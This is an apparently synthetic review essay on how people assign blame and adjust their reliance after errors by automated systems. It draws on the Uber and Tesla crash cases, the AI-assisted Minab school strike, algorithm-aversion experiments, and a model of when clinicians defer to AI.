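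Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 they charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Critics of such outcomes often use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails.

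### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, who was paid to supervise a prototype, George McGee was an ordinary customer using Tesla's Autopilot. He was supposed to monitor it, but on 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was badly injured.

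McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, which left McGee with the other 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, implying a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Although the jurors found McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, they evidently thought Tesla deserved severe punishment.

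Each side gave the jury a different account of what could have prevented the crash. Tesla argued that the distracted driver, McGee, was entirely at fault, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) notes. In closing arguments, its lawyer pointed out that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing, and said that the dropped phone caused the crash. The victims' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, attacked a decision Tesla made years earlier. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, he said that even choosing the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people. If the name had been more modest, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road.

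Tesla's argument closely fits Hitchcock and Knobe's account of causes. The car, the road and the driver were the same on every earlier trip, so dropping the phone stands out as the abnormal event. But the argument works only if jurors consider McGee's trips alone. Among all the people who use Autopilot, someone drops a phone every day. A juror who thinks about those drivers will see distraction as normal, and may wonder why Tesla sold a system that depended on drivers paying attention.

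Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Someone with a minor part in an accident may still have behaved very badly, so the foundation also needs its other claim, that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw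 out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's own share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief, lists the appeal as pending.

### A better machine is always imaginable

In its brief, the Chamber urges the court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. Tesla made a similar point after the verdict, saying that no car from 2019 or since would have prevented the crash. The dispute is partly about whether the imagined alternative to the Model S should be a typical car of that year or the best one anybody could have built.

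Gary Marchant and Rida Bazzi (2020) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that the makers of automated cars could face a great many lawsuits. A maker may be sued even when its car did not cause the crash, because a more capable machine could always have avoided it.

Suppose a drunk driver runs a red light and hits a car that is crossing on green. If a person was driving the second car, her injured passenger has little reason to sue her, because everyone knows roughly how fast a person can react. If software was driving, the passenger's lawyer can ask why the cameras didn't detect the speeding car sooner, or why the program didn't brake before entering the junction. Jurors know of no limit on how well software can drive, and an expert who has studied the crash can usually describe a sensor or a rule that would have prevented it. The passenger therefore has a plausible case against the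 company that made the software, even though the drunk driver caused the collision. The company probably also has more money than the drunk driver.

Marchant and Bazzi's argument implies that lawyers will ask jurors to imagine flawless software, rather than an ordinary driver, in place of the real software. That would produce more liability for machines even if jurors were not prejudiced against them.

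Even when a maker can be sued over a design, the lawsuit may fail. In many US states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, so imagining a better machine is not enough. An alternative that prevents one crash may also cause others. Uber added its one-second pause because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is also dangerous, though the pause looks indefensible in light of Herzberg's death. Jurors see the crash that a different design would have prevented, but they have to rely on experts to learn about the crashes it would have caused. A maker that expects to win may still prefer to settle, because defending the design in court is expensive and the jury might disagree.

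### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182. US military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

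Many people immediately suspected AI. The US military was planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets. Anthropic's language model Claude summarised documents for it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame.

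A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different account, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They blamed the human analysts who build target lists for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Albergotti wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, and that a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst did notice the changes and flagged them in 2019, but that nobody saw the note because the military's computer systems were not connected.

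In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* described a later failure. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the warnings were part of the platform for preparing targets. If this is right, the commanders resemble the radiologist who overruled a correct flag, and it is just as easy to think "if only they had heeded the warning". But a general warning about old data is less specific than a flag on one scan, and whether it should have stopped this strike depends on how many other targets carried the same warning.

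In a third account, reliance on AI played a larger part. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

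These accounts are mostly compatible. A wrong label could have stayed in a database for years, passed into Maven's recommendations, and gone uncorrected because people trusted the software or ignored a warning. The accounts differ in which of these steps is imagined going differently. Petraeus's remark doesn't settle the question either, since a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on a recommendation.

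Several facts that would help in choosing between these alternatives are not public. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven did more than repeat the old label, or whether the people who approved the strike saw a warning about this site. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, which Albergotti's sources describe as the usual step when a reviewer notices something odd. In April, an independent investigator submitted findings to US Central Command, which runs operations in the region. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report. For now, the public accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

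The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This remedy suggests that Central Command's officers imagine AI catching the mistake, while critics of Maven imagine people spending more time on each target.

### Comparing cases with experiments

Cases like these are useful because they show which alternatives people raise without a questionnaire. After Herzberg's death, people imagined a more attentive operator, an earlier alarm and better software, a range that few experiments offer participants. However, the alternative someone voices may not be the first one that came to mind. Tesla's lawyer, for example, had good reason to talk about the phone whatever he privately thought.

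None of these cases has a matching case without AI. For Benavides, the match would be a crash in which a driver dropped his phone in a car without Autopilot, but the family would then have had much less reason to sue the carmaker. Minab is roughly comparable to the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which US officials attributed to outdated maps and databases. The CIA dismissed one officer over it. But that strike killed three people, and its victims, politics and press coverage were all different, so comparing the two reveals little about how AI affects blame.

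Famous cases are also unrepresentative. Herzberg was one of 36,560 people who died in crashes on US roads in 2018, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate. Hardly any of the others are known outside their own towns. As a hypothetical example, suppose people blame the software in 20 of 100 crashes involving automated cars. If journalists cover 16 of those 20 and only 8 of the other 80, readers will see the software blamed in two thirds of the crashes they read about, though people blamed it in only one fifth of all the crashes.

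The law also limits who can be blamed and which alternatives count. Software can't be a defendant, so a court could act on an imagined alternative about Uber's program only if it was restated as one about Uber or Vasquez. US law bars most claims against the government over combat, so an American jury is unlikely to ever divide the fault for Minab. The most precise alternative in the Tempe case was Uber's statement that its newer software would have braked more than four seconds before impact, but even that would have been hard to use in a lawsuit. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them.

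## Algorithm aversion: how seeing an error changes reliance

After a machine makes a mistake, people must decide whether to keep using it. Psychologists study this decision by measuring reliance, or whether people follow a system's advice or let it decide for them. Reliance can differ from blame because it depends on what people expect to happen next and what else they could use. A patient may blame a surgeon for a botched operation but go back to him because there is no other surgeon nearby. In the driving experiments by Zhang and colleagues, attitudes to self-driving cars predicted trust after an incident but hardly predicted blame.

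Studies of reliance are useful for research on imagined alternatives because participants usually choose between a machine's answer and a person's. Researchers therefore know at least one alternative that participants had in mind.

### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on why people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In three, participants played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank for success among their classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same facts. In the other two, participants and a model ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers.

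In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- One group saw no forecasts before choosing.
- One saw a person's forecasts and the true results.
- One saw the model's forecasts and the true results.
- One saw both sets of forecasts and the true results.

Everyone then chose whether their pay in an official round would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. In the first four experiments, the person's forecasts were the participant's own, and in the last they came from someone who had taken part in the first experiment. In the second experiment in the table, everyone saw both sets of forecasts.

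| Task | Participants | Person's average error | Model's average error | Fall in share choosing the model after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 361 | 26.6 percentiles | 22.1 percentiles | About 40 points |
| Applicants | 206 | 28.6 percentiles | 22.6 percentiles | No comparison group |
| Airline passengers | 410 | 8.9 ranks | 4.5 ranks | About 13 points |
| Airline passengers | 1,036 | 8.3 ranks | 4.3 ranks | About 16 points |
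| Applicants, judged by someone else | 354 | 26.6 percentiles | 22.0 percentiles | About 24 points |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published test statistics. It compares people who saw both forecasters with people who had not seen the model perform.

The model was more accurate in every experiment. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 610 (83%) saw the model make smaller errors on average. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment this difference could have been due to chance. Choosing their own forecasts cost them money. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

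The fall was smaller in the airline task, where people's error was about twice the model's. This suggests that participants gave accuracy some weight. But accuracy may not explain the whole difference, because the airline participants also came from an online panel rather than a university laboratory and bet on one forecast instead of ten.

### What participants learned from the errors

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. In all four experiments that tested this, participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it perform. In three of them, the human was the participant, and seeing their own performance did not clearly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. In the experiment where the human was someone else, confidence in that person fell from 3.11 to 2.79 on a five-point scale,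 and confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86. Participants' leniency toward themselves may therefore explain much of their apparent harshness toward the model.

Some of the participants' more specific beliefs point the same way. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. Among people who had seen the model perform, the first number was 15.2, and among people who had made practice forecasts, the second was 8.4. So both expectations fell by about half. (They were still far too high, since the model actually got about 6 right and people got about 2.)

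Confidence also can't fully explain the choices. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its forecasts, but only 55% if they had. Participants also rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice.

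### A slight adjustment

In the first experiment of a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' scores on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Two of the four groups had to accept or reject the model, and differed only in whether they could change its forecasts. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles.

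The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% by 5 and 68% by 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so it gives people a very weak alternative. Likewise, having options that could not have prevented the crash made the drone operators in Faas and colleagues' study feel more responsible.

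In a further experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with the model, which some had to use exactly as it was and others could adjust. After learning how far off the forecasts had been, those who had been unable to adjust them became less satisfied and less confident, while the others' satisfaction and confidence did not change significantly. Being able to make adjustments also seems to have made people more willing to use the model without them later. In the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who had not.

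One explanation is that people can picture themselves correcting the next mistake. But the wish for control may not be specific to machines. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred using a past participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

Control does not always improve accuracy. When people could change half of the model's airline forecasts by any amount, they chose the model more often but did no better overall than people who could not change the forecasts, partly because some of their changes were large and wrong. People can also want control that exposes them to blame, such as the manual mode in the experiments by Arnestad and colleagues.

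### Algorithm appreciation

People are often quite willing to rely on an algorithm before they see it fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants to estimate something, gave them advice and let them revise their estimate. They then calculated how far each person had moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

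For example, someone who first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears advice of 163 and changes her answer to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight on the advice is 0.45. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

Participants in each experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' answers.

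| What participants estimated | Number of people | Weight on advice from an algorithm | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive someone would find a stranger | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Participants gave more weight to the algorithm in all three tasks. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction task. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to people.

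These findings are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also mostly chose the model, or were indifferent, before seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on the accuracy of the advice. But seeing an error does not always lead people to reject a machine. In work by Dijkstra from 1999, cited by Logg and colleagues, people still preferred an "expert system" to a human adviser on logic problems after seeing the system err.

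### Who the alternative is

Whether people choose an algorithm depends heavily on whose judgment is the alternative. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 403 people chose which forecast would determine their bonus in the airline task. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in the two groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale. People had more confidence in themselves (2.86) than others had in a fellow participant (2.53). Those who could choose themselves therefore had a more attractive alternative than the other group, but did not find the algorithm less attractive. A researcher who offered only the choice between the algorithm and oneself might mistake self-confidence for distrust of machines.

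People may be less likely to prefer an algorithm's advice when the alternative is a human expert rather than a random participant. Logg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. This preference may be reasonable, since a patient has little reason to think that an unfamiliar computer knows as much as a doctor. Experts themselves may resist advice from any source. The 70 national security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had advice from an algorithm.

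Seeing a human alternative does not necessarily reduce reliance on an algorithm. When Logg and colleagues presented a human adviser and an algorithm side by side, 39 of the 52 people who chose between them (75%) chose the algorithm. The researchers had suspected that this presentation might reverse the preference for algorithms, because it gave participants what they called a counterfactual to the algorithm's advice. However, nobody had seen either adviser make a mistake, and an alternative may matter more after an error that the alternative might have avoided.

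### Two large reviews

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Its central idea is that people prefer AI to humans only if they think it is more capable and the task does not require attention to one person's particular needs. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting, for example, according to MIT Sloan.

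When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

Individual studies differ widely from these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the range in which 80% of new studies should fall, calculated after removing eight outlying results. For capable AI on impersonal tasks, the range runs from a slight preference for humans (0.14) to a strong preference for AI (0.67). The two conditions therefore give only a rough prediction for any one system. MIT Sloan notes that coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI was at each task. Where the coders and participants disagreed, the analysis may have put a study in the wrong category.

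The review compares preferences across tasks rather than before and after an error. Still, its framework suggests that people might switch to a human if an error makes them doubt that the system is more capable, which is one of the two conditions for preferring the system. On this view, imagined alternatives matter mainly because people compare the system's ability with a human's.

Consumers may be slightly more averse to AI overall. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. Responses to robots were the most negative, whereas the *Psychological Bulletin* review found more favourable responses to physical robots than to software. The reviews pooled different kinds of study, which may explain the conflict. Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion was weaker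 in more realistic studies and changed over time. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 943 results from marketing and concludes that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

The *Psychological Bulletin* review includes no studies from after 2022, so it provides little evidence about people who use capable chatbots every day. These people have seen AI make many mistakes, and many still use it. They may have learned to expect errors, or they may have no human alternative who answers in seconds at any hour. An experiment would not detect the second possibility if it always made a person's forecast as easy to get as the algorithm's.

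### The expectation of perfect automation

A common explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect machines not to make mistakes. According to Stachowicz and Idzikowska's *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) called this expectation the "perfect automation schema". If people hold it, a machine's error should surprise them more than a person's and be harder to forgive. Stachowicz and Idzikowska also cite Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) for this idea, and Renier and colleagues (2021) for the suggestion that people react more harshly to algorithms' errors partly because they expect algorithms to be more precise and objective.

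The forecasting experiments only partly support this. Participants overestimated the model at first, but they also overestimated themselves. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had seen only the model's forecasts said that it had performed about as well as they had expected (an average of 2.99, where 3 was the midpoint of the scale). They reported little disappointment, though they may have forgotten their original expectations.

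Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose humans because they think only a human might get a forecast exactly right. Participants in every group thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast.

Reactions to machine and human errors are also hard to compare fairly if the errors differ in size. Stachowicz and Idzikowska kept the error the same. They asked 212 people, mostly young adults, to imagine buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. An algorithm or a human expert gave advice, and the decision always turned out badly. Some participants read that they had followed wrong advice, and others read that they had rejected correct advice.

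| Average rating out of 5 | Followed algorithm's wrong advice | Followed expert's wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Disappointment | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the source again | 1.86 | 2.04 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. Disappointment leaned in the opposite direction from what we would expect if participants had believed the algorithm was perfect until it failed. Participants were less willing overall to use the algorithm again, but this was also true after rejecting good advice from it. That looks more like a general preference for experts than a special penalty for a machine's error.

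The result is too weak to rule out such a penalty. With about 55 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. It also measured regret and disappointment poorly, since answers to questions about the same emotion were often inconsistent.

If people lose more confidence in machines than in humans after the same error, they are not necessarily biased. In an invented example, a manager thinks a forecasting program is 90% likely to be a good one that errs in 2% of cases and 10% likely to be a bad one that errs in 20%. She thinks an employee is 90% likely to be a good forecaster who errs in 15% of cases and 10% likely to be a poor one who errs in 25%. After each makes one mistake, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the program is good from 90% to 47%, but lowers the chance that the employee is good only to 84%. The program's mistake is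 more informative because a good program would rarely have made it.

But the manager should now expect the program to err in about 11% of cases and the employee in about 17%, so she should still use the program. It can be reasonable to lose confidence in a program quickly and still be a mistake to switch to the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made that mistake when they bet on themselves after watching the model do better.

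### Errors that count against other systems

An error may also affect reliance on systems that did not make it. In four experiments, each in a different setting, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people generalized more from one AI's error to other AI systems than from one person's error to other people. The researchers attribute this mainly to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Longoni and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2023.

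Whether this generalisation is a mistake depends on what the systems have in common. If a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian in the rain, every other car running the same program will probably have the same weakness. One human driver's tiredness or poor eyesight does not carry over to other drivers in this way. But the error is much weaker evidence about a different company's car, and almost no evidence about a program that reads X-rays. People who treat "AI" as a single thing may therefore be right to generalise within one product but wrong to extend the conclusion to all AI.

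Generalising from one program's error to all AI may also remove an alternative. After seeing a bad doctor, a patient can imagine seeing a better one. But a patient who thinks one diagnostic program's error reveals a defect in all of them has little reason to think another program would have done better, so a human doctor becomes the obvious replacement. That could turn a complaint about one program into aversion to AI in general. Dai and colleagues' explanation does not require this step, though, because someone who thinks AI can't learn has a reason to avoid it without imagining any particular replacement.

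### Apologies and explanations

If people avoid a system because they think it will repeat its mistake, explaining what went wrong should help more than expressing regret. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people about rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots based on large language models. People generally preferred the explanatory apologies, although they sometimes favoured empathic ones when the chatbot's error was a biased answer.

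This fits the idea that people want to know whether an error will happen again, and that they see bias as more than a technical fault. But people can like an apology without relying on the chatbot afterwards. An explanation can also sound convincing without making the next answer more accurate.

Accepting blame may help too. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small 2022 study of 37 people, participants found AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and more effective at recovering from errors when the agents apologised sincerely and accepted the blame than when they shifted it to others. Accepting blame implies that the agent could have acted differently, which is usually a reason to expect it to do better next time. Neither study compared the AI with a human who apologised in the same way, so it is unclear whether apologies reduce any extra penalty for machines.

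### Alternatives, accuracy and learning

Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives at work 20 minutes late. They expect most people to dismiss the mistake if they chose the detour themselves, but to lose confidence in a GPS that chose it. In both versions, the driver can think "if only I had stayed on my usual route", and the usual route would have worked equally well. If people react differently, they must either think of that alternative more easily when the GPS was wrong or care about something else.

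The forecasting experiments offer some evidence on how seeing a real human alternative affects confidence in a model. People who saw both the model's forecasts and their own could compare each of the model's errors with their own forecast for the same case. They could see that their own forecasts were sometimes closer but usually further off. People who saw only the model's forecasts could not make this comparison. Yet the comparison made little difference to confidence in the model, which was 2.63 among people who saw both sets of forecasts and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's in the first experiment, and 3.36 and 3.34 in the larger airline experiment.

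This counts against the idea that people avoid the model because they see a person doing better. It does not rule out a subtler version of that idea. People who saw only the model's errors may have imagined that they would have done better, while people who also saw their own errors may have remembered the few times they had done better. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants what they were thinking when the model made its mistakes.

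Beliefs about accuracy help to explain why people often choose an algorithm before it errs, and why confidence in themselves makes them choose it less. In the second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose the model less often when they earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. This easier target made them more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. Beliefs about accuracy don't explain why people who were equally confident in the model and the human, or who had seen the model outperform the human, still tended to choose the human.

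The belief that humans learn better than models could fill that gap. Participants rated the two on learning from mistakes and getting better with practice in the four experiments that included these questions. On a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better), average scores were 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes and similar for getting better with practice. Someone with this belief might reasonably bet on a person who is slightly worse now but will soon improve.

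The belief that people would learn from their errors was wrong in this task. Participants in the second experiment were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles in the practice round and 28.6 in the official round, while the model's error stayed at 22.6. They received no feedback during the official round, so they could not learn from those forecasts. In the experiment with a past participant, that person's forecasts were already fixed when people bet on them. Some people may still have believed that the practice round had taught the past participant something, but expected learning seems a better explanation for everyday reliance on people who will go on working than for these bets.

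The evidence for learning is also indirect, because none of these experiments varied whether the model could learn. Researchers could show all participants the same errors and tell half of them that the model would be updated using those errors before the official round. They could also tell half of each group that they would find out afterwards how much the other choice of forecaster would have earned. If people avoid the model because they think it can't learn, they should choose it more often when they are promised an update. If they avoid it because they dread thinking "if only I had trusted myself", they should choose it less often when they expect to see what the other choice would have earned.

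## What blame does to human oversight and to trust

In the forecasting experiments, people who bet on the wrong forecaster lost only a little money. A radiologist deciding whether to follow an AI has to consider how patients, colleagues and courts will judge her if she is wrong. She may therefore choose the answer that is easier to defend over the one that is more likely to be right.

### How blame can make deferring attractive

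Suppose that the radiologist and the AI disagree about a scan, exactly one of them is right, and she has the final say. The AI is right with probability *q*. If she accepts the AI's answer and it is wrong, she receives an amount of blame *a*. If she overrides the AI and it was right, she receives *b*. Nobody blames her for a correct diagnosis. Her expected blame is:

deferring: (1 − q) × a

overriding: q × b

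Deferring is the safer choice for her when the second amount is larger than the first, which happens when:

q > a / (a + b)

| How people assign blame | a | b | She defers if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally for both mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1/2 of the time |
| Twice as much for overriding a right AI | 1 | 2 | 1/3 of the time |
| Twice as much for accepting a wrong AI | 2 | 1 | 2/3 of the time |

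If people blame an overseer equally for overriding a right AI and for accepting a wrong one, she can minimize blame by following whoever is more likely to be right. If they blame her twice as much for overriding a right AI, she will defer even to an AI that is right in only 40% of disagreements, because her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she defers and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she overrides. Over 100 disagreements, she will make 60 mistakes instead of 40. If they blame her twice as much for accepting a wrong AI, she will override an AI that is right 60% of the time, which also leads to 20 extra mistakes.

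An AI can be very accurate overall and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a radiologist. Suppose that the AI reads 90% of scans correctly and the radiologist 93%, that each scan is either normal or abnormal, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on roughly 16% of scans, and the AI will be right on only about 40% of those.

Most radiologists also care about their patients. If every mistake causes her another 3 units of distress, whether she deferred to the AI or overruled it, the threshold in the second row rises from 1/3 to (1 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 6) = 4/9. She would then overrule the AI that is right 40% of the time but still defer to one that is right 45% of the time.

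A threshold other than 1/2 can be appropriate. Missing a brain bleed usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary second scan, so a good radiologist will sometimes act on a warning that is probably false. Blame distorts her decision only if it makes one mistake worse for her, relative to the other, than it is for patients.

### Which mistake people blame more

Mock jurors seem to blame doctors more for overriding an AI than for following it, at least when its advice is conventional. Americans in the chemotherapy experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues thought that when the AI advised the standard dose, it was more reasonable for a doctor to follow the advice than to reject it. When the AI advised an unusual dose, they judged both choices about equally reasonable. A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to accept conventional advice but little reason to prefer either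 choice when the advice is unusual. Some legal scholars had expected fear of lawsuits to make doctors reject unusual advice.

The radiology verdicts suggest a similar pull toward the AI. In Bernstein and colleagues' brain-bleed case, 50% of people sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed, and 73% sided against one who missed a bleed that the AI had caught. Using those percentages as *a* and *b* gives a threshold of about 0.41. This is only a rough guide, because the share of people who find a doctor negligent does not measure how much the doctor would suffer from their verdict.

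Overriding an AI may also leave more evidence of a mistake than deferring to it. If a radiologist dismisses a bleed that the AI flagged, the flag stays on file, but if she defers to an AI that flagged nothing, there may be no record that she correctly suspected a bleed.

Doctors in interviews, however, often worry about being blamed for following AI. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), nearly all clinicians agreed that the lack of clear liability rules made them less willing to rely on AI. One psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a harmful recommendation because the psychiatrist was the clinician of record. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also expected the doctor to be at fault if a patient died after the doctor trusted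 the machine, but other physicians in that study worried about disagreeing with the AI.

Both worries are reasonable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a clinician may be liable for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. It also cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Until courts decide more of these cases, doctors have to guess what *a* and *b* are, and their guesses may differ from what jurors would do. The interviews record what clinicians say about AI, so they don't show how often fear of blame changes a diagnosis.

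### Managers who could blame their adviser

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023), tested whether people accept bad advice when it protects them. They asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to decide how many walking frames a company should produce. Each manager received a sales forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI. Both gave the same forecast, which was poor because the researchers had used a method unsuitable for growing sales.

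Managers could change the adviser's forecast and earned slightly more if their final number was accurate. If it was off by more than 10%, they had to write a justification to the company's board, but some managers were exempt if they left the forecast unchanged. For these managers, *a* was close to zero, so anyone who cared only about avoiding blame should have accepted the forecast however bad it looked.

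| Adviser | Average change, no excuse | Average change, with excuse | Average error, no excuse | Average error, with excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% | 16.98% | 18.40% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% | 16.96% | 16.97% |

With the excuse, managers changed the human's forecast only about half as much, and their final forecasts were slightly worse. They did not do this with the AI's forecast. This suggests they preferred to share blame with a human, but the evidence is weak. If managers treated both advisers alike, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers also excluded 82 people who failed comprehension questions, which left 56 managers with the excuse and 87 without it. If more people failed the questions in the groups with the excuse, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

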